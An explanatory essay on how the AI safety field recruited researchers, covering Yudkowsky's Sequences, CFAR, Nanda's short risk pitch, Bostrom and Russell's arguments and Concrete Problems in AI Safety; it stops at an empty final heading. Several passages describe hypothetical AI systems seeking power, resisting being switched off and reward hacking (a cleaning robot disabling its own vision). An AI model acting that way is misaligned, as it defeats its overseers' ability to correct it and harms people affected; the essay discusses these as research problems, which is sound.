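# Recruiting AI safety researchers: teaching general reasoning or arguing directly about the risk

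## What are the ways of recruiting people into AI safety?

AI safety is work meant to prevent serious harm from AI systems. Much of the field grew out of concern about existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. The field has been very small for most of its history, so its members put a good deal of effort into recruiting, but they disagreed about how to do it. For example, a recruiter talking to an able mathematics undergraduate who has never thought about the subject could teach the student to reason better and leave AI for later, argue immediately that advanced AI might kill everyone, or offer an unsolved technical problem without mentioning extinction.

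### Three strategies

One way is to teach general epistemics, meaning habits and methods for forming true beliefs on any subject, such as putting a probability on a claim or noticing when one is defending a belief instead of testing it. The teaching presupposes no conclusion about AI. The recruiter is betting that a student who reasons well will eventually encounter the question of advanced AI, see that it matters and turn to it unprompted. The student may not pick up the habits, or may pick them up, examine the arguments about AI closely and find them weak. A recruiter who believes in the method ought to regard that second outcome as a kind of success.

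A direct risk argument makes an explicit case that advanced AI could cause catastrophe, as a reason to work on preventing it. In early 2022 Neel Nanda, who had recently joined the AI company Anthropic, set out a deliberately short one in *Simplify EA Pitches to “Holy Shit, X-Risk”*. Nanda thought a newcomer needed to accept only one of two claims: that AI has at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction within Nanda's lifetime, or that biological threats such as engineered pandemics have at least a 0.1% chance. The case for the AI claim is roughly as follows. Evolution produced human intelligence under severe constraints, so engineers can plausibly do better. AI systems tend to find unexpected ways of meeting the objectives people give them, and the right objective is notoriously hard to specify. A highly capable system that could make plans and understood the benefits of power might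 then have a reason to compete with humans for it.

Nanda left out the moral philosophy about future generations that often came with such pitches, because every extra claim gives listeners another chance to disagree. If 80% of listeners accept each step, and the steps are independent, 64% will accept a two-step argument and about 33% will accept a five-step one.

Nanda conceded that the short version of the pitch can pass on the conclusion that people should work on AI without the habits of mind that led others to it. If early recruiters had made an equally brisk case for fighting global poverty, they might have built a movement that never considered AI. A community recruited by its conclusion may also be slow to notice when that conclusion needs to change. Nanda accepted this drawback, partly because the pitch was only for introductory material and careful reasoning could come later. The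 worry deserves more weight if the conclusion is more likely to be wrong, so people who find the risk obvious will worry less.

Problem-first recruiting attracts researchers with well-defined technical problems, without first asking them to accept an argument about catastrophe. A student might study how to train a system that can game the measure of its success, or how to work out what a neural network is computing from its internals. People take up such problems because they are interesting or publishable, or because ordinary products need the answer. Someone who doubts that AI could cause extinction can do this work as well as someone who believes it, but has little reason to keep working on reducing that risk when a more attractive problem comes up in a related area.

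### Four pathways

Four pathways into the field recur in the history of AI safety. A pathway is the community, institution or body of writing through which a person came to the field, as distinct from a strategy, which is something a recruiter does.

Some people come to AI safety through writing about rationality on LessWrong, a website built around Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays on how to reason. The site's readers and writers became known as the rationalist community. Yudkowsky also helped found the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) describes as influential in the field's development.

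Some people came to AI safety from machine-learning research. They already knew how to build AI systems, or were learning to, and could encounter safety within their own discipline through papers, supervisors and colleagues. The best-known paper to introduce researchers to safety in this way was *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Dario Amodei and colleagues published in 2016. Harding and Kirk-Giannini credit it with setting AI safety's early technical agenda. It described its subject as unintended and harmful behaviour arising from the poor design of real systems, which can interest an engineer who has no view on humanity's future.

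Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to find the ways of doing the most good. Its members compared causes, and many moved to AI because they judged it the best. Two EA institutions are particularly important for recruiting: 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, and Open Philanthropy, a foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving.

Some people enter AI safety through policy work on AI governance, which covers the laws, institutions and agreements that steer AI. They may come from law, government or security studies, and may first encounter the subject on the job. Many of the employers are new. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) dates the Centre for the Governance of AI to 2018, the UK's AI Security Institute to 2023 and the European AI Office to 2024.

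Rationalists, effective altruists and machine-learning researchers have each brought people into AI safety. Recruiters can teach reasoning, argue about the risk or hand out problems, and the same community may use more than one of these strategies. Among rationalists, essays on reasoning were drawing readers to LessWrong while MIRI argued explicitly that systems with badly specified objectives would end up in catastrophic conflict with what people want.

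Effective altruists mix the strategies even within a single article, so either one could persuade a reader. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* uses the movement's general method of comparing problems by their scale, their urgency and how few people work on them. It also argues directly that AI could replace human labour in the most economically valuable fields, which could transform society as deeply as industrialisation did. It argues that this change could come very fast, especially if AI systems take over AI research, and that such fast change would bring existential risks, which are neglected but open to useful work.

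In November 2023, *Tom Barnes's Quick takes* (Barnes, 2023) noted that over about six months EA organisations had begun to talk less about longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a central moral priority, and more about global catastrophic risks by name. Open Philanthropy, for example, had renamed its longtermist community growth team to refer to building capacity on global catastrophic risks. Barnes mildly opposed the shift, thinking it might bring more resources to work on AI and pandemics but could leave other long-term projects short of resources and weaken the community's habits of reasoning. Nanda had been willing to accept a similar downside.

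This makes any survey harder to interpret. A researcher who says 80,000 Hours brought them into the field may have been persuaded by a general method for comparing causes or by a specific argument about machines that seek power.

### How a pathway can shape a field

If people who came through one pathway favour a certain kind of research, there are at least three possible reasons. The pathway may have attracted people who already favoured that research, or it may have taught participants to favour it. Funders and peers may also have rewarded them for it once they joined the field.

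Attraction is the easiest of these to overlook. It produces a selection effect, a difference between groups that comes from who joined them rather than from what joining did to them. Suppose a department where one student in five prefers proofs to experiments offers a voluntary course on probability and argument. Fifty students sign up, and because the course sounds like mathematics, 30 of them prefer proofs. A year later, 30 of the 50 want to do theoretical research, three times the rate in the whole department. The organisers conclude that the course turns people into theorists, but it changed nobody's mind. Asking the students about their preferences before the first class would have exposed the mistake. If the course had more applicants than places, allocating places by lottery and following up all the applicants would have been better still.

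If teaching produces the preference, it should be weaker or absent before entry and appear afterwards. People may learn a doctrine this way, or they may learn a vocabulary, or a sense of which questions are worth asking and what a good answer looks like.

Rewards can attract people who neither arrived with a preference for the work nor acquired one. A newcomer with no particular taste for theory will still write theory papers if that is where the grants and respected colleagues are, and may stop when the funding goes elsewhere. Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe how the boundaries of any discipline affect what researchers feel obliged to read, whom they work with, how they judge each other's results, and whom governments and journalists treat as experts. These effects become more entrenched once journals, conferences and funding bodies form around the boundaries.

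The three mechanisms also reinforce one another, because the people a pathway attracts early on later become reviewers and grantmakers. This makes the mechanisms hard to separate in a small field with little data on people from before they joined.

### How large the field is

In the most detailed public headcount, from September 2025, McAleese estimated that about 1,100 full-time equivalents worked in AI safety, counting two half-time workers as one person. About 600 did technical work and 500 did non-technical work such as governance, policy and advocacy. McAleese's estimate for 2022 was about 400, with 300 technical and 100 non-technical.

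For the 2025 figure, McAleese listed every organisation that seemed to work on AI safety, 70 technical (67 of them still active) and 49 non-technical, and estimated the staff of each from its team page, LinkedIn and published output. McAleese called the final number for each organisation "an intuitive guess". For large companies, McAleese counted only teams working full-time on technical safety or interpretability, the study of a neural network's internal workings.

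That rule gives small numbers for some places where people do a lot of safety work. McAleese counts 40 technical people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, a total of 85, compared with 50 at the UK's AI Security Institute alone. One commenter put DeepMind's team at more than 40, and McAleese agreed that the companies might employ many others who work on safety some of the time. The count covers universities mainly through a few named groups, such as ten people in one MIT group and nine around the researcher Jacob Steinhardt. It can easily miss a professor and two doctoral students who work on a safety problem in a department that never uses the phrase "AI safety".

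The growth figures need more caution than the totals. Part of the rise from 400 to 1,100 reflects a longer list of organisations. McAleese also estimated the numbers back to 2010 by assuming that each organisation had always been its present size, which inflates the early years. A commenter who had been around in 2015 remembered at most 30 people doing research on existential risk from AI, while the model gave about 50. Another noticed that McAleese's newer dataset put more researchers in past years than the older one had. This commenter reasoned that if each recount adds people whom earlier counts missed, the present total could be too low by 50 to 100%. McAleese pointed out that some of the upward revision comes from the constant-size assumption, so the correction is probably smaller.

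The 2022 figure has some support. Benjamin Hilton's January 2023 article for 80,000 Hours, *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, also estimated about 400 people, three-quarters of them in technical research. The number was very uncertain, and Hilton's 90% confidence interval ran from 200 to 1,000.

No newer estimate is as detailed. The current version of 80,000 Hours' *Loss of control* says 1,100 may be an undercount, because that figure covers only organisations that openly call their work AI safety. It estimates that "a few thousand" people work on major AI risks, not all of them on AI systems seeking power. In March 2026, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026) wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred. Olson was working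 from a rough estimate of staffing at the AI companies, so the two figures probably describe different groups. Between one thousand and a few thousand people seems a reasonable estimate for the whole field.

### What counts as AI safety

Researchers disagree about what counts as AI safety, so better records would not settle the number. Harding and Kirk-Giannini distinguish three conceptions of the field. Under the Safety Conception, it includes any project that aims to prevent or reduce any harm from AI systems, such as removing racial bias from hiring software. Under the Catastrophic Conception, the field is wholly or mainly about catastrophic harm from future systems. The Engineering Conception defines the field by its method, as a branch of safety engineering, the discipline that identifies hazards in designed systems and manages the risk. This definition excludes philosophical work on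 whether intelligent machines would seek power, as well as proposals to license large models.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that many researchers profess the first idea but act on the second, treating work on bias, privacy or misinformation as marginal. They want the field to adopt the Safety Conception in practice. They argue that it explains what the field's standard projects have in common, and that adopting it would stop policymakers from ignoring experts on social harms because of a label. They answer the objection that such a broad definition covers everything by arguing that it still excludes questions about legitimate power and about justice for people whom AI has already harmed.

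*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) proposes a different definition, in which safety is the property of a system that avoids causing unintended harm despite uncertainty about its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use. Protection against deliberate attack counts as security instead. This definition would exclude several firms in McAleese's technical list, which has a category for AI security. For anyone who holds the Catastrophic Conception, his non-technical list is also too broad, because it includes the AI Now Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, both known mainly for work on AI's present effects on society.

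The argument for the Safety Conception is about what "AI safety" ought to mean, but the history of recruiting depends more on what recruiters meant by it. Those who argued from existential risk had something like the Catastrophic Conception in mind. They were looking for people to prevent human extinction, so they would not have counted it as a success if a student went on to audit hiring software.

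## Why did some of the field's founders teach reasoning before arguing about AI?

Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted more people to work on preventing an AI catastrophe, but he did not mind if many of the people he taught did something else. He explained why in March 2009, in *Rationality: Common Interest of Many Causes*. He had spent years trying to win support for the Singularity Institute, later renamed MIRI, and had made little progress. Eventually he set aside the case for his own project and began teaching people to reason well.

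In 2011 he told an interviewer that research on AI could never compete for donations with a charity for sick kittens unless the audience already understood some basic facts about how people misjudge large stakes. So he had gone back to explain those facts first.

Yudkowsky did most of the explaining in blog posts. According to the EA Forum's short history of LessWrong, he and the economist Robin Hanson were the main writers of Overcoming Bias, a group blog that began in November 2006. From August 2007 Yudkowsky posted daily for 21 months. When he founded LessWrong in March 2009, these posts became its first content. He grouped them by theme and set an order for reading them, and readers call them the Sequences.

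### The argument for teaching reasoning first

Yudkowsky argues across several essays that people reason badly about advanced AI unless they have prepared for it, and that supporters who accept the conclusion but cannot reason about it are not much help. He also argues that people who reason well will see that the problem matters and do good work on it.

Yudkowsky had encountered a lot of bad reasoning about AI. When he described the problem of building a powerful AI that would be safe for people, which he called Friendly AI, listeners would quickly suggest one simple goal to give it. *The penultimate book of rationality* (2018), a blogger's summary of Yudkowsky's Sequences, links several of them to this experience. On that account, he had to write about evolution, losing sight of one's purpose and runaway enthusiasm for an idea before he could explain what was wrong with the simple goals.

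One of Yudkowsky's examples came from biology. Some biologists once expected animals to breed less so that their group would not run out of food. Michael Wade later tested selection between groups in the laboratory by repeatedly breeding from the groups of flour beetles with the fewest adults. The beetles ate one another's eggs and larvae rather than breeding less. The biologists had imagined the solution that a considerate human would choose, but nothing about evolution made that solution more likely. Yudkowsky thought people made the same mistake when they imagined how a machine would pursue a simple goal, and the beetle story was meant to make readers less prone to it.

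Other essays dealt with motivation. People show scope insensitivity when their concern fails to grow with the size of a problem. In a study Yudkowsky liked to cite, people offered about $80 to save 2,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds and $88 to save 200,000. Someone who thinks this way may agree that extinction would be terrible but still donate to the local animal shelter instead of to efforts to prevent it.

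He expressed his doubts about poorly prepared supporters in *The end of sequences*, the post that closed the series in April 2009. He wrote that any idea capable of producing great enthusiasm is dangerous, even if it is necessary. He feared that once he turned to other work, somebody would take his ideas and get them all wrong.

The third claim is the most ambitious. Yudkowsky came closest to describing a test of it in *Raising the Sanity Waterline*, a March 2009 essay about religion. He imagined a course in general reasoning whose teacher could not mention religion or hint at it. Five years later, researchers would count how many students had lost their faith and compare the result with a control group. His list of what to teach included the rules of probability, how to resist pressure to conform, and how to tell a real answer from a phrase that merely stops people asking. He thought nearly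 all of it would fit into one undergraduate course with no prerequisites.

Yudkowsky expected to lose many of his students to other causes, but he found this acceptable because other groups could teach reasoning too. Atheists and campaigners for legal marijuana, for example, also gain when people think more clearly. If every such group taught a little reasoning alongside its own message, each would lose some of the people it trained and gain some trained by others. This works only if the groups can talk about reasoning without constantly promoting themselves. He also thought that telling people "this is the best thing you can do" was poor salesmanship. That claim is only slightly more motivating than "here is a cool thing you can do", is much harder to prove, and invites comparison with every other good cause the listener knows.

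In *The end of sequences*, he admitted to "ulterior motives" and said that all the inclusiveness had been a pretence, since he had spent 21 months betting that help would eventually reach his own cause. But he had kept to the pretence faithfully, because the inclusiveness had to be real to help his cause. He encouraged readers who did not share his priorities to support life extension, cryonics or the charity evaluator GiveWell, and to mention who had sent them.

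### How well the argument holds up

Even if people reason badly about AI, they may not need a course in reasoning to understand the risk. In a 2022 discussion of CFAR, the Center for Applied Rationality, one commenter recalled being convinced about fifteen years earlier by a short story about postage stamps, without knowing any of the probability theory that the Sequences teach. The commenter had also met very clever people who found no fault in the argument but couldn't take it seriously, and rather dim people who understood it at once. The commenter suspected that a willingness to hold odd opinions mattered more, and suggested looking for people who already had it instead of trying to teach it. That is one person's experience, but it fits the short pitch that Neel Nanda later recommended, which assumes no training. If it is typical, the Sequences may have worked largely by attracting people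 who were ready to be convinced.

How well a supporter needs to reason depends on the job. A researcher choosing which problem to work on needs good judgement, because nobody can supply the answer in advance. A donor needs much less. One reader of *The end of sequences* responded by giving the Singularity Institute $30, which was worth the same however the reader had decided to give it.

The number of recruits also matters. Suppose 1,000 people read essays on reasoning and ten of them turn to AI safety, while another 1,000 hear a direct argument and thirty do. Counting only AI safety, the essays do more good if each of their recruits contributes more than three times as much as each recruit from the direct argument. Yudkowsky would also have counted what the other 990 readers of the essays did for other causes.

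The third claim is the hardest to defend, since skill in reasoning may not carry over from one subject to another. Yudkowsky cited Robert Aumann, a religious man who won a Nobel prize for work in game theory, as evidence that even laureates have not learned the basics. But Aumann also proved a famous theorem about how rational people should respond to disagreement. A sceptic could conclude from Yudkowsky's own example that someone can master the mathematics of belief without applying it to the beliefs that matter most to them.

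In a 2016 debate about CFAR, a commenter retold a similar story that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman had told about his own mistake. Kahneman had helped to identify the planning fallacy, the habit of underestimating how long a project will take. He was leading a team writing a textbook on judgement, and he asked each member to estimate how long it would take to finish. The guesses clustered around two years. Then he asked the team's curriculum expert how similar groups had fared. About 40% had never finished, and none of the others had taken less than seven years. The team carried on anyway and took eight years. The commenter told the story to show that experts often fail to apply what they know, and so need training. Another commenter thought it was evidence against the training, because if the discoverer of the bias couldn't avoid it, his students were unlikely to do better. A third objected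 that people may become less prone to a bias without becoming immune, which seems right but doesn't settle how much less prone they become.

Teaching reasoning first also risks circularity. Yudkowsky inferred from a scientist's religious faith that the scientist was not applying the rules of evidence. A recruiter can similarly count each student who comes to worry about AI as a success for the teaching and each one who doesn't as a student who has not learned, so that no result counts against the method. To avoid this, the recruiter would need a measure of good reasoning unrelated to AI, plus the control group that Yudkowsky imagined for his course.

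The content of the teaching also leaned somewhat toward AI. In *Go Forth and Create the Art!*, from April 2009, Yudkowsky told readers that he had developed his techniques while working on his own projects, which was why he had written so much about explaining minds in terms of simpler parts. His main project was AI. Someone who worked through the Sequences spent many hours thinking about minds as mechanisms and about what an ideal reasoner would do, which is good preparation for agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means for a system to reason and pursue goals.

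### Essays, fellowships and a novel

LessWrong gave the Singularity Institute an audience it could recruit from openly. Anna Salamon, who worked at the institute, began using the site in late 2009 to look for visiting fellows. Her *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis* asked applicants how their skills could improve humanity's long-term odds. The institute offered a room, meals and, if necessary, airfare, but no other pay. Those terms suited people who were young, free to travel and already interested, and LessWrong had many such readers.

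Yudkowsky believed this indirect approach was working. In the 2011 interview, he said the institute had been growing faster and attracting more interesting people since he had begun explaining the basics. He was in a good position to notice, but interest in AI was growing for other reasons too, and nobody knows how the institute would have done if he had spent those 21 months arguing about AI.

He also taught reasoning through fiction. In *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, which he published online in instalments between 2010 and 2015, Harry grows up with a scientist for a stepfather and investigates magic by experiment. The plot is built around hypotheses, biases and plans that go wrong, and has very little to do with AI. It reached many people who would not have read an essay on probability.

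In 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker within effective altruism, recommended $28,000 to give copies of the novel to medallists at the International Mathematical Olympiad and the European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad. This was an unusually pure example of recruiting by teaching general reasoning, because the gift contained no argument about AI and the recipients were teenagers with exceptional mathematical ability who had not yet chosen careers. The strong selection effect also makes the book's influence hard to judge. If a medallist later became an AI safety researcher, the book might have contributed, but young mathematicians of that standard were likely to encounter machine learning anyway.

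### CFAR and cause neutrality

According to a commenter on *Ozy's thoughts on CFAR's mission statement*, Yudkowsky founded LessWrong to improve people's reasoning, and CFAR was the next attempt. The website had not done enough, so the Singularity Institute started projects of its own. These distracted its staff too much, so it spun them off as CFAR, with Salamon in charge. The commenter said that Salamon, like Yudkowsky, sincerely valued rationality for everyone and had AI risk in mind all along.

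CFAR taught its techniques at residential workshops. For its first few years it presented itself as cause-neutral, meaning that it would teach people to think and act more effectively whatever their goals, without steering them towards a cause of its own.

Salamon later said that the first short courses in 2012, when CFAR was still legally part of the institute, included a class or two on AI safety. CFAR then dropped the subject from its official programme. AI safety remained a large part of Salamon's own motivation, though she thought some of her colleagues did not share that motivation. It affected which applicants she wanted to admit. She also wanted probability theory in the curriculum partly because she thought people needed it, or would at least find it helpful, to follow the argument about AI.

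If a good number of CFAR's alumni went into AI safety, the workshops may have changed their minds, or CFAR may have admitted people who were already heading that way. Salamon's recollection gives a reason to take the second explanation seriously when judging CFAR by its alumni.

From 2015 CFAR also ran programmes that were explicitly about AI. In the MIRI Summer Fellows Program, young mathematicians and computer scientists spent several weeks on CFAR's techniques and MIRI's research problems. In the AI Risk for Computer Scientists workshops, which started in 2018, programmers spent a few days on the same techniques and on open discussion of the risk. MIRI used these workshops to find staff. These programmes combined the two strategies, so participants learned to examine their beliefs and heard the argument about AI in the same week, often from the same people.

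### The change of December 2016

CFAR gave up cause neutrality in December 2016. In *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety* (2016), Anna Salamon announced that CFAR now aimed to improve thinking among the fairly small groups of people tackling existential risk. She named three groups: AI researchers, graduate students and managers who cared about the problem; effective altruists choosing careers; and rationality enthusiasts who wanted to understand how good thinking works in a subject as confusing as AI safety.

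Salamon adapted Yudkowsky's argument to a time when AI safety had become respectable. Barack Obama and *The Economist* were now discussing it, so a shortage of supporters was no longer the main obstacle. Salamon thought the quality of the field's collective reasoning was holding it back. Making AI safe is a research problem, and in her view nobody yet had opinions that others could simply copy to succeed. CFAR would therefore teach general thinking skills to the people who had to do the research, rather than spread its own current views.

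She called this "Brier boosting", in contrast to boosting a signal. The Brier score measures forecast accuracy. A forecaster who gives an event probability *p* scores (1 − *p*)² if it happens and *p*² if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. The mathematician Jonah Sinick pointed out in the comments that boosting a Brier score would make it worse.

Sinick also had a more serious complaint, which is quite relevant to rare catastrophes. Suppose an event occurs after four people have given it probabilities of 0.5, 0.4, 0.01 and 0.000001. The person who said 0.4 loses 0.11 points more than the person who said 0.5. The person who said one in a million loses only about 0.02 more than the person who said one in a hundred, although that error seems far worse. With a logarithmic score, which gives a penalty of −ln *p* when the event occurs, those differences are about 0.2 and 9.2. Most arguments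 about existential risk are over whether a small probability is very small or merely small, so a school for people who work on it has good reason to prefer the logarithmic score.

CFAR's readers were divided over the new aim. One commenter on *CFAR’s new focus, and AI Safety* had enjoyed a workshop that May and had been willing to attend partly because CFAR was, or at least appeared to be, separate from MIRI. This person supported teaching rationality but was very sceptical of much of MIRI's work, and found it embarrassing to be linked with AI safety at all. Another commenter thought AI safety was important but expected that, if CFAR made it an explicit aim, students would feel more pressure to accept the community's view that it matters and would be less likely to think the question through. This commenter would have preferred a new organisation for AI, with CFAR left as it was.

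Salamon replied on 12 December in *Further discussion of CFAR’s focus on AI safety*, explaining which parts of cause neutrality CFAR would keep and which it would not. CFAR would still give students all the information they would want from their own point of view, even if it thought some of that information was likely to lead them to the wrong conclusion. It would introduce them to capable thinkers who disagreed with CFAR, and let their own values and arguments develop in any direction. Her general rule was that CFAR should not use any method that would work less well if students knew about it.

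CFAR would, however, focus on AI safety, because Salamon thought the organization was too small to divide its effort equally among all causes and all kinds of people. It would ask who could contribute more to AI safety with better reasoning skills, and which of those people it could train. The general workshops would continue for the time being, partly because she valued an independent community of people interested in rationality and partly because CFAR needed the fees.

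She also admitted that she had badly handled the situation of two colleagues who joined in 2012 expecting to build a cause-neutral organisation. She blamed poor planning more than any intention to deceive, and thought a clearer mission would make it easier to be honest with people. Several readers agreed, and one described feeling a lot of relief. Another, a donor who had long suspected that CFAR favoured certain causes, decided to stop giving it money.

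Salamon's rule protects students well against manipulation, because a teacher breaks the rule by hiding the purpose of an exercise or leaving out the best counterargument. It protects them less well against social pressure, which can work in the open. A student may know that everyone at the dinner table thinks AI is the world's most important problem and would be pleased to gain a colleague, and still find it hard to disagree.

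The longest objection came from a lawyer who worked on homelessness, had attended one of the first courses in 2011 and donated a modest sum to CFAR each year. The lawyer worried less about the students than about the subject CFAR was trying to invent. If the staff taught mainly people who worked on AI risk and then socialised with people who agreed with them, they would be tempted to discover and promote only methods of reasoning that supported their priorities. They might also miss techniques that other kinds of people would have found. Focusing on AI made this worse because work on AI risk gets so little feedback. Anyone can look up the global temperature to see whether efforts against climate change are succeeding, but AI risk has no such measure, and the experts who might notice a failure would be CFAR's own students.

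The lawyer did not object to running some seminars for AI researchers, but thought it was a mistake to go from spending half of CFAR's effort on this work to spending all of it. The lawyer argued that the change might even increase the risk from AI, because losing outside ideas would do more harm than a few extra seminars would do good. Another commenter replied that the lawyer had overlooked the main benefit. If everyone in a group knows that all the others are committed to AI safety, they can make plans that depend on one another, and the commenter argued that a school that presents itself as neutral cannot offer this.

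A group whose members all share a goal can coordinate better but is less likely to hear that the goal is wrong. Which effect matters more depends on how sure one already is about the risk from AI, so arguing about it could not persuade many people on either side. The lawyer noticed this too, and remarked that a lawyer working on homelessness preferred a broad school while the mathematicians and engineers who worked on AI preferred a narrow one.

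Salamon never liked having to choose between rationality and AI safety. When Stephanie Zolayvar (2016) posted *The Center for Applied Rationality has historically had a "cause-neutral" mission* on a debating site to discuss CFAR's change of mission, Salamon asked for a button to mark it as the wrong question. She wrote that CFAR should be about "Rationality for its own sake, for the sake of existential ...", but admitted she hadn't found a clear way to explain what she meant. Others found CFAR's official wording unclear too, and a reader of *CFAR’s new mission statement (on our website)* warned that its jargon would drive away some of the people CFAR hoped to attract.

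### What became of CFAR's students

CFAR tried to find out whether its workshops helped people. Its main study compared participants' survey answers from shortly before a workshop with their answers about a year later. It included 135 people who attended between February 2014 and April 2015 and answered both surveys. The surveys covered well-being, personality, habits and productivity, and on average participants reported improvements on a number of measures.

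The study had no control group, so it cannot show that the workshops caused the improvements. People often sign up for a course when they are dissatisfied with their lives, and many would have felt better a year later anyway. Those who got little from a workshop may also have been less likely to fill in the second survey. Even if the workshops did make people happier and better organised, that would not show that they reasoned more accurately, let alone about AI.

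CFAR's supporters pointed to particular people instead. In the 2016 debate, one of them argued that CFAR had helped to change the standing of AI safety. Leaders of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, had attended CFAR workshops, and CFAR had inspired many of the institute's volunteers. The institute then held a conference that brought Elon Musk together with leading AI researchers, and Musk pledged $10 million for safety research. If CFAR contributed even modestly to that, its contribution may have mattered more than anything an average over 135 people could reveal. But the organisers were already interested in the future of humanity, and they might have held the conference without attending a workshop.

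After that first course in 2011, the lawyer expected to see rationalist tycoons, professors, mayors and Olympic athletes, whose achievements would draw more people into learning to think clearly. Five years later, the lawyer instead saw some happy families, some engineers who were perhaps 10 to 20% more productive, and a couple of research institutes whose results nobody could check until it was too late. A defender replied that this overlooked the start-ups the community had helped, and the effective altruists who had applied what they gained from CFAR and Yudkowsky's essays to causes other than AI.

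By 2022 Salamon thought that CFAR had misunderstood rationality for most of its history. In her view, it had focused on giving individuals enough skill, but a large part of rationality is resisting pressure from groups and from the systems of ideas that hold them together. Some of her colleagues had made this point at the time, but she had not known what to do about it. Her later view concedes much of the 2016 objection, because a student surrounded by people who all share one conclusion needs the skill that CFAR had neglected.

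CFAR stopped holding its general workshops around 2020. In the autumn of 2025 Salamon announced that it would try them again, starting with two pilots. She also asked people to call it "a" Center for Applied Rationality, so that it would no longer seem to be the one official center for the subject.

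## What happened when the case was put to machine-learning researchers?

Recruiters could not expect many machine-learning researchers to work through the Sequences before thinking about AI risk, so they had to argue directly about the risk or offer a problem to work on. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued directly, Bostrom in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In 2016, six researchers, four of them at Google Brain or OpenAI, offered problems to work on.

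### The direct argument

Bostrom argued that a machine far more intelligent than people could have almost any goal, and that almost any goal would give it reasons to acquire resources and stop people from switching it off. If its designers had specified the goal badly, they might get no chance to correct it. He did not claim that such a machine was close, but he thought the problem was hard enough that researchers should start on it well in advance.

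Russell's version was shorter and closer to engineering. In the wording researchers saw in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), he argues that human values are very hard to pin down, so the goal people give a system may not match them. He also argues that any sufficiently capable system will tend to preserve itself and acquire resources, because both help with whatever task it has.

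Russell also gave a mathematical reason to expect trouble. If a system optimises a function of *n* variables, but its objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often set the others to extreme values. Suppose a system maximises a factory's output. Each tonne of waste it tips into the river, up to a limit of 1,000 tonnes, adds 0.01 units of output. The objective leaves out the river, so the best plan is to tip all 1,000 tonnes for a gain of ten units. The engineers can add the river to the objective, but they also have to think of everything else they care about.

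Russell had written the leading AI textbook, which gave him a standing among AI researchers that a philosopher lacked. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) described his later book, *Human Compatible*, as valuable partly because it showed that top scientists now thought AI safety was worth writing books about.

Many researchers were still unimpressed. In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, asked fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) when they expected superintelligence. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 replied, with 67.5% choosing "more than 25 years" and 25% choosing "never". Etzioni concluded that few experts saw AI as a threat to humanity.

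Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had asked only about timing, and that Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years". Bostrom had asked about the danger in his survey of the hundred most-cited AI researchers, and more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. Etzioni later apologised for quoting an anonymous AAAI fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump.

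Other researchers responded to the argument by denying that superhuman AI was possible. Russell wrote in IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* that he was surprised to hear this from people in the field.

### Five problems and a cleaning robot

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, cited Bostrom's book but set its scenario aside. "One need not invoke these extreme scenarios to productively discuss accidents", they wrote, and they thought that doing so could lead to speculation that lacked precision. They described five problems, using the example of a robot that cleans an office:

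- Avoiding negative side effects. The robot may knock over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- Avoiding reward hacking. If it earns its reward when it sees no mess, it may disable its own vision.
- Scalable oversight. It should throw away sweet wrappers and keep stray phones, but it cannot ask people about every object it finds.
- Safe exploration. It should experiment with ways of mopping, but never by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
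- Robustness to distributional shift. What it learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor.

None of this depends on believing that AI could cause extinction. Someone who thinks superintelligence is impossible still has good reason not to sell a robot that breaks vases. But the first problem is very close to Russell's argument, because the vase is a variable that the objective leaves out. Amodei and colleagues had turned part of that older worry into something small enough to test in a laboratory. They also expected all five problems to become more important as AI systems grew more capable.

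They also showed readers where to start. An obvious way to prevent side effects is to penalise the robot for changing its surroundings, for example by the distance *d*(*s*ᵢ, *s*₀) between the present state *s*ᵢ and the initial state *s*₀, but a robot with this penalty would resist every change, including those people make. It would be better to compare the present state with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing. That requires a definition of "nothing", which is awkward if the robot is carrying a heavy box, because letting go would not be passive.

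Another idea is to penalise the robot for having too much influence, measured by how much information its actions could carry about the future. On that measure, a button that cuts off power to a million homes counts as only one bit of influence, because the robot can either press it or not. A graduate student could try to fix any one of these failures and publish the result.

Researchers soon did work of this kind. *Concrete Problems* appeared in June 2016, and *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) introduced simple test environments for four of its five problems. Standard learning algorithms did well at earning the visible reward but failed where it did not capture what the designers wanted, because they had no mechanism for dealing with the difference.

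This shows that the problems were usable, but it is harder to say how many people the paper brought into the field. *AI Safety Gridworlds* traces distributional shift to work from 2009 and safe exploration to work from 2014, and Amodei and colleagues acknowledged that much had already been written about both. They found less earlier work on side effects and reward hacking, so their paper probably made more difference to research on those two problems.

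### What a conversation could change

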